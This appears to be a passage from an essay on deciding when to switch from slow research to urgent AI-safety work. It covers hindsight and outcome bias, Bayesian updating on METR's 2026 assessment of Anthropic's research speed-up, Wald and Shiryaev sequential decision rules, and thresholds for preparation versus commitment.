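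Expectations can also reverse the bias. One explanation for the bias is that people react more strongly to harm with an unusual cause, and acting is usually the more unusual choice. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues tested this in 2002 with a story about two soccer coaches whose teams had just lost. One coach changed the lineup, the other kept it, and both teams lost again. Most people thought the coach who kept the lineup would feel more regret. When the story left out the earlier defeat, most people thought the coach who changed it would.

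Since METR's assessment, a theorist whose colleagues are leaving for urgent work has been in much the same position as the coach who changed nothing. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, people will ask why the theorist stayed. Suppose leaving too late is four times as bad as leaving too early, but fear of blame makes the theorist treat it as eight times as bad. The probability of short timelines that justifies leaving then falls from 20% to 11%, and a theorist who thinks short timelines are 15% likely would leave when staying was the better choice. The American health secretary felt similar pressure over swine flu in 1976.

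### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people rate the same decision differently depending on its result. In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and increase his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. People rated the decision more highly when the man survived than when he died, although they knew everything the physician had known. When Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants, they found a larger effect than the original, even among people who said outcomes should not count.

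News about the rejected option also affects how people judge a switch. Ritov and Baron (1995) found in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* that people preferred changing a production process to leaving it alone, until they learned that the rejected option would have done even better. Likewise, a team that switches to safety testing may do useful work and still look foolish if someone else finishes the theory it dropped.

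Hindsight bias changes what people think the odds were. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%. Those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. In a second experiment, he asked people who knew the result to answer as if they didn't, and they still overrated its likelihood. Chen and colleagues (2021) reproduced this with 890 participants. The effect is usually modest. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues put the average at about 0.4 standard deviations.

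Suppose the student switched at a 25% probability of short timelines, just above the 20% threshold, and AI turns out to be far off. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 25% but still calls the switch a mistake. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the evidence supported only 10%, puts that into the formula and concludes that the student should have stayed. Hindsight bias is harder to catch because the reviewer seems to be following the rule.

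A reviewer can learn something from results when nobody knows what the decision-maker was thinking. Baron and Hershey thought that judging by results usually works and that people were extending the habit too far. But a single result is weak evidence about whether a switch was sound, because even a sound switch will often prove premature. Success can also remove the visible evidence that action was needed, as it did with the year 2000 repairs.

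### Jurkovic's three forecasts

People can misjudge a decision before anyone knows the outcome, if they judge it by the latest forecast. Jurkovic, who now urges safety workers to lobby for a pause, has published a series of forecasts that shows how. He defines AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. His first forecast appeared in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2024), and he later added two updates:

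| Date | Median for AGI | Time left | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | End of 2027 | 3 years | |
| February 2026 | End of 2029 | Nearly 4 years | His predictions for 2025 were slightly too bullish, and AI had affected the world less than he expected |
| November 2026 | About the end of 2027 | Just over 1 year | METR's assessment |

Suppose a student read the first forecast and left a doctorate that would have ended in December 2027. The student calls timelines short if AGI arrives by then, and considers staying too long twice as bad as leaving too early, which gives a threshold of 33% for leaving. Jurkovic's medians imply that the chance of short timelines was 50% in December 2024 and about the same in November 2026. For February 2026 he gave only the later median, so suppose the chance then was 25%.

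On these numbers, leaving looks right in 2024, premature in February 2026 and right again in November, although the student made only one decision. Whether that decision was sensible depends on the 50% and the evidence behind it. The February forecast matters for a different decision, whether to go back. The tradeoffs are different too, because by then the student has lost a year of the doctorate and may have a useful job.

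In a later review of his post, Jurkovic no longer endorsed its timelines but thought its recommendations still stood. One recommendation was to apply directly to an AI company instead of spending a year elsewhere to gain credentials, which could be good advice whether AGI is three years away or five. Another reader rejected the post's premise that long timelines were unlikely, but still called the post "fairly sane & sober, given that premise".

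The reasons for the February update are also easy to check, because Jurkovic wrote some of them down beforehand. In 2024 he warned that AI could match his benchmark predictions without giving strong evidence for three-year timelines, since benchmark results could be far removed from real-world effects.

### Should people have updated sooner?

Many others changed their forecasts in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's findings had surprised them. He made only minor updates because he had already made major ones, and he wrote that anyone making a major update now had probably made a mistake earlier. Nine days later, he added that people should have made many of these updates "months ago".

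A large update doesn't by itself show an earlier mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks short timelines are 20% likely. A new study has an 80% chance of finding fast progress if timelines are short and a 10% chance if they are long. If it finds fast progress, the forecaster should move to 67%, even though 20% was a reasonable estimate before the study.

A forecaster who expected the finding would be mistaken to wait for it before updating at all. One who was 70% confident that this study would find fast progress should already have given short timelines a probability of about 86%. Mowshowitz makes a similar point when he asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

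Some of the evidence was public before METR reported. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Mowshowitz points to a safety report for a new Claude model, published about six weeks before METR's report, that estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On 24 October, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were the main exception. Readers who had assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

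Other evidence was mixed or private. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that one measure of the length of tasks AI could complete was on trend or slightly below it, and that strong results from Anthropic's Mythos model might be a fluke. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says its author would have radically shortened their timelines if that claim had been true, but Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey behind it. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report, which outsiders could not see, put the speed-up at just below 2x and said it might be higher.

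Mowshowitz's criticism is fair when applied to people who ignored the August and September figures, but it is partly hindsight if it means that outsiders should have made November's forecasts without November's data. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. They may all have made the same mistake, but the answer was evidently not obvious.

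Dated forecasts would help to settle the argument. The most aggressive model used by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as November's. If someone had published a forecast in August that gave it a 30% chance, the result would favor that forecast over the model by more than 7.5 to 1. People who only say afterwards that they had already updated don't deserve the same credit.

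### Writing the decision down

Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that reviewers can't simply ignore an outcome they know. It is safer to record the reasons for a decision when making it. For the student who left in December 2024, the record might look like this:

| Entry | What the student writes |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Jurkovic's forecast, recent benchmark results, a job offer that expires in January |
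| Meaning of "short" | AGI by December 2027 |
| Probability | 50% |
| Costs | 1 for leaving too early, 2 for staying too long |
| Threshold | 33% |
| Reasons to reconsider | AI has much less effect on real work in 2025 than predicted |
| Review date | February 2026 |

A reviewer can then check whether the evidence supported 50%, whether the cost estimates left out anything important, and whether the choice followed from the numbers. A student who wrote 15% and left anyway made a bad decision by their own estimates, even if AGI arrives in 2027. If possible, someone who wasn't involved in the decision should do this review within weeks, before anyone can know the outcome.

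Organizations should also record decisions not to switch. If a foundation writes every three months that it is keeping its doctoral program because it puts short timelines at 15% and its threshold for switching is 20%, a late switch can also be traced to the people who made the decision. Its staff can also ask whether they would move to slow work if they were already doing fast work. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a similar "reversal test" in 2006 to expose a preference for the status quo.

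Records of forecasts alone are less useful because they usually leave out the costs. One entry in the AI Futures Project's log of Kokotajlo's forecasts connects a forecast to a cost. In February 2024, he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50%.

Keeping records has drawbacks. One forecaster who posts his numbers partly to keep a record worries that they will anchor his later estimates, since someone who updates properly should often disagree with their past self. People who expect a review may also set the costs of switching too early or too late to justify what they already want to do. An organization can make that harder by agreeing on the costs before it looks at the latest forecasts.

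Even honest records give limited feedback on the probabilities. If an organization bases 20 decisions on the same AI forecast, the decisions will mostly look good or bad together, so the results will provide little more evidence about its judgment than one decision would.

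## Setting the threshold when evidence keeps arriving

New forecasts and measurements of AI progress come out every few weeks. A student with a 20% threshold therefore has to decide whether to act on today's probability or wait for the next report, and what to do if that report supports the opposite decision.

### Two reports that disagree

Suppose the student starts with a 10% probability of short timelines, and a research group then starts publishing reports on the pace of AI progress. Its reports find fast progress 60% of the time if timelines are short and 20% of the time if they are long. A finding of fast progress therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a finding of slow progress 0.5 (40% divided by 80%).

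1. The student starts at odds of 1 to 9, or 10%.
2. The first report finds fast progress. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%, and the student leaves the doctorate.
3. The second report finds slow progress. The odds fall to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

If both reports had come out on the same day, the student would have stayed in the degree, but that doesn't mean the student should go back now. Suppose returning would recover 60% of the loss from leaving too early if timelines are long, but incur the full loss of 4 if they are short. Returning is better only if the probability of short timelines is below 0.6 / 4.6, or about 13%. At 14%, the student should keep the new job, while a classmate who never left should finish the degree. The gap between the thresholds for leaving and returning keeps people from changing jobs after every report.

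Checking repeatedly also makes it more likely that the student will be misled by chance. The student reaches 20% when the combined likelihood ratio of all the evidence reaches 2.25. If timelines are long and the student never stops watching, the chance of eventually reaching 20% can be as high as 1 / 2.25, or 44%. Raising the threshold to 33% lowers that maximum to 22%, and raising it to 50% lowers it to 11%. Clinical trials have the same problem, so many require very strong evidence to stop early and less as the trial goes on.

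### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked on repeated checking in the 1940s, when factories wanted to inspect goods more efficiently. An inspector who always tests a fixed number of items may keep testing long after the answer is clear. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for collecting cases only until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

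The investigator first decides how often each mistake is acceptable. Suppose the student accepts a 10% chance of switching if timelines are long and a 20% chance of staying if they are short. The approximate boundaries for the combined likelihood ratio are:

- Switch at (1 − 0.2) / 0.1, or 8.
- Stay, and stop watching, at 0.2 / (1 − 0.1), or 0.22.
- Between the two, wait for more evidence.

Two findings of fast progress in a row would give a ratio of 9, enough to switch, while three of slow progress would give 0.125, enough to stay. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

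### What waiting is worth

Wald's inspector pays for each test but loses nothing else by taking longer, whereas fast work may achieve less if the student starts it later.

Suppose the student is at 25% after the first report and can wait three months for the second. With the usual costs of 1 for switching too early and 4 for switching too late, leaving now has an expected regret of 0.75. If the student waits, and then leaves only if the second report finds fast progress, there are four possibilities:

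| Timelines | Second report | Probability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Fast progress | 15% | The loss from starting three months late |
| Short | Slow progress | 10% | 4 |
| Long | Fast progress | 15% | 1 |
| Long | Slow progress | 60% | 0 |

The last three rows add up to 0.55. Waiting is therefore better if 15% of the loss from starting late is less than 0.20, which means a loss below about 1.33. The same calculation at other probabilities gives the threshold for leaving immediately:

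| Loss from waiting three months, if timelines are short | Threshold for leaving now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 2.67 or more | 20% |

If the student can wait for one more report without loss, they should leave now only if a finding of slow progress would not change the decision, which is true when their probability is above 33%. The threshold rises to 50% with two such reports coming and 67% with three. Someone who always expects another such report will never leave. Once waiting causes a loss of 2.67 out of a possible 4, the next report comes too late to be useful, and the threshold returns to 20%.

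These figures are for a student who cannot return after leaving. They also show why two people with the same probability and costs may set different thresholds. A theorist can wait for more evidence if starting safety testing in the spring would be just as useful, but a campaigner whose legislature stops accepting bills in February cannot.

### Shiryaev's quickest detection

In Wald's test, the truth stays the same while the evidence builds up. Planners may instead want to know whether something has begun, such as AI speeding up its own development. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a problem of this kind in the early 1960s, according to *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011). His rule minimizes:

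probability of a false alarm + λ × expected delay

Here λ is how bad each period of delay is relative to a false alarm. If λ is 0.1 per month, ten months of delay are as bad as one false alarm. Shiryaev assumed that the change, if it hasn't happened yet, has the same chance of happening in each period. He proved that the best rule is then to sound the alarm when the probability that the change has already happened passes a fixed threshold. A higher λ lowers that threshold.

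Under this model, the probability can rise without any news. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the change has already happened and a 2% chance each month that it will happen if it hasn't already. After six months of evidence that points neither way, the probability is 20%. To hold it at 10%, each month without news would have to be evidence against the change, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.83. A foundation's year-old estimate may therefore be out of date even if nothing dramatic has happened since.

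Small changes take a long time to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a noisy series whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. Shiryaev's method, with a threshold of 80%, took about 500 observations to detect it. Reducing false alarms also lengthens the delay, but by less when the change is larger. By a formula in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 observations to the delay if the average shifts by half a standard deviation, but only about 5 if it shifts by a whole one.

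Shiryaev's formula treats every false alarm as equally bad and every month of delay as equally harmful, but neither is quite true of AI. Switching a year too early wastes much less than switching 15 years too early. Halme and Koivunen describe a version that measures how early the alarm was, as a factory would if it replaced a machine part before it failed.

They also describe a method by H. Vincent Poor for cases where each extra month of delay does more harm than the last. If the harm grows by 10% each month, his rule multiplies the accumulated evidence by 1.1 every month. Over a year of neutral evidence, this has about the same effect as one report with a likelihood ratio of 3.

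Planners can accept many false alarms when each one does little harm. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) analyzes a detector that starts again from zero after each false alarm, for cases where missing the real change would be far worse than a false alarm. An AI company could use such a detector to decide when to rerun its safety tests, but a foundation could not use one to decide when to break up a research team, because it can't put the team back together after each mistake.

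### METR's report as evidence

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is partly a detection of this kind, since it dates the start of the faster progress to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the result implies that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in the last year. The assessment therefore became public about a year after the change began.

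To use the report, a reader needs to know how much more likely METR was to publish that result if timelines are short than if they are long. Suppose a real speed-up of this size has a 40% chance if timelines are short and a 5% chance if they are long, for a ratio of 8. If METR also had a 10% chance of mistakenly reporting such a speed-up when there was none, the probabilities of seeing the report become 46% and 14.5%, and the ratio falls to about 3.2. Someone who initially gave short timelines a 10% chance would then move to 26% instead of 47%. Either figure justifies switching for someone who can't wait, but only 47% does for someone who can wait without losing anything.

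Such a mistake is possible. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4 times, when it included other developers' models, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the speed-up was not real. Lorica adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

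Readers also have to decide how much to trust the evidence that Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers. They can infer little from the redactions, because a company would probably hide its training methods whether progress was fast or slow. METR's judgment deserves weight because it took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models, and because it could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. But METR's own staff were unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, so trusting METR does not remove that uncertainty.

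A speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance under all of the AI Futures Project's August models. But a result that is improbable under every available model mainly shows that the models were wrong. Lifland and colleagues drew that conclusion and looked for the error in their models, but reached no firm answer. Until they find the error, nobody can calculate a reliable likelihood ratio from those models.

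Many later forecasts reuse METR's evidence. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff members' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The dates are close together, but a mistake by METR or Anthropic would affect several of the methods.

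Suppose METR's report has a ratio of 3, and a reader gives the same ratio to each of three forecasts based on it. The reader multiplies four 3s to get 81 and moves from 10% to 90%. If the forecasts add nothing new, the correct figure is 25%. A reader can double-count news stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) in the same way. A forecast deserves extra weight only for what its author would have concluded without METR's report.

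Other evidence exists, though much of it is weak:

- **Staff surveys.** In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.
- **Company revenue.** Todd found in the spring that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. This doesn't depend on METR, but much of the rise came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, becoming a larger part of the total.
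- **Earlier forecasting errors.** In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra wrote that her January forecasts for AI's software skills in 2026 already seemed much too conservative. She reached this view months before the November report, but she relied on METR's tests.

### How much evidence governments should need

A student can act on a private guess, but a government has to justify its decisions to people who don't share its guesses. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI well enough to base government policy on it.

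They consider three ways to estimate such a probability. Insurers count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no comparable past extinctions from which to estimate the risk from AI. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the risk of a large one, but no similar theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. The upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among expert forecasters.

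A good forecasting record on other questions doesn't solve this. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a figure below 1%. Someone using Brier scores would need about a trillion forecasts to detect the error reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI development, because they think a government should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

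One reader replied that the risk could be high as well as low, so governments should also check that their policies help if it is high. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), partly because they let the public see who predicts AI progress accurately.

Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her fears do. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumors even when they are informative. She thinks strict rules of evidence slow science down but allow people with very different starting beliefs to agree on the strongest findings. She also thinks that with AI these rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology is changing faster than scientists can study it.

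The threshold formula shows how long such agreement might take. Suppose independent reports with a ratio of 3 come out every six months, and everyone has a threshold of 20%:

| Starting probability of short timelines | Ratio needed | Reports needed | Wait after the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 1 | None |
| 1% | about 25 | 3 | 1 year |
| 0.1% | about 250 | 6 | 2.5 years |

A government that waits for the most skeptical group to be convinced acts two and a half years later than the least skeptical group would have, which may be too late if timelines are short.

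Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against basing a law on one person's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction. Their case against using evidence like METR's is weaker, because they accept forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. They also don't object when companies and other private decision-makers use forecasts of extinction, so a foundation choosing between doctorates and safety tests can use the formula without violating their rule. They could still object to a law based on METR's report, since a government can't explain evidence that Anthropic has redacted. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena would let legislators examine the evidence without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

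### Separate thresholds for preparation and commitment

One way to act before the evidence is conclusive is to give each action its own threshold. A foundation might estimate its costs like this:

| Action | Cost if timelines are long | Loss from not acting if they are short | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an emergency bill | 0.05 | 1 | 5% |
| Pay for extra tests of new models | 0.2 | 1 | 17% |
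| Stop funding doctorates | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |

If the foundation's probability went from 10% to 25% and then to 14%, as the student's did, it would draft the bill at the start, pay for tests after the first report and let that funding end after the second. It would never stop funding doctorates, so it would have no students to win back. The method works only if the foundation estimates each cost separately. If the bill is useless without the tests, for example, the two need a joint threshold.

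### Triggers named in advance

People can also agree beforehand on what evidence would make them act. Anthropic set an early-warning threshold for the acceleration of AI research, but people disagreed about where it was. Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up as less than twofold, but Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought in November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

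METR's interval for the speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A company that waits for proof of a doubling may therefore wait until the true speed-up is well above two. A better trigger would be a set probability, such as a 30% chance that the speed-up exceeds two, as estimated by an outside evaluator.

Triggers also work better if some of them come long before the final event. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true at around 6%. Its author credited Anthropic for making a prediction but wished it had included intermediate ones. The post also described the progress needed through 2027 for the prediction to be likely, so readers could check the forecast as time passed.

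### Valentine's date for reconsidering

Most triggers are for speeding up, but *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes one for slowing down. It says people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. The aim was partly to find out whether distress, rather than evidence, was making disaster always seem imminent.

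Agreeing on a date early makes it harder to keep postponing the question, but 2028 is a poor test of most forecasts. Suppose one person gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by January 2028 and a skeptic gave it 1%. If it hasn't arrived by then, that outcome was only about 1.24 times as likely under the skeptic's forecast (99% versus 80%). One commenter estimated that about 80% of recorded predictions would be unaffected by such a result. Another called working flat out now and relaxing in 2028 "exactly the wrong policy", because people should save their energy for when the danger is closer. A later comment exchange suggests that Valentine no longer supports the original policy.

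Valentine also admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today". If METR is right about the past year, the condition already looks hard to meet. The commenters suggested signs that would be easier to check, including companies no longer planning much larger training systems and their revenue no longer growing. One commenter expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived, and thought 2032 or 2034 would be a more reasonable time to reconsider. A foundation that has moved to fast work could use such signs to decide when to fund doctorates again.

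### Plans that survive both outcomes

Mowshowitz's test, which needs no threshold, is that a plan should work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. He thought some people were overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a real possibility.

Meeting both demands means giving up some expected value. Suppose a slow plan is worth 10 if timelines are long and nothing if they are short, while a mixed plan is worth 6 either way. At a 25% probability of short timelines, the slow plan is worth 7.5 on average, so choosing the mixed plan gives up 1.5. If the probability should have been 50%, the slow plan is worth only 5 and the mixed plan is better. Someone whose forecast has moved by that much within a year has good reason to choose the mixed plan even when their current forecast is 25%.

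A field can meet the test more easily than one person can, because its members can divide the work. For example, a theorist does not need a fallback for 2027 if colleagues are already testing the models due that year.

Perhaps no plan can pass the first half of the test without slowing AI development. Mowshowitz says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies build it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time. On that view, even researchers who expect to have ten years should want someone working now on how to slow development.
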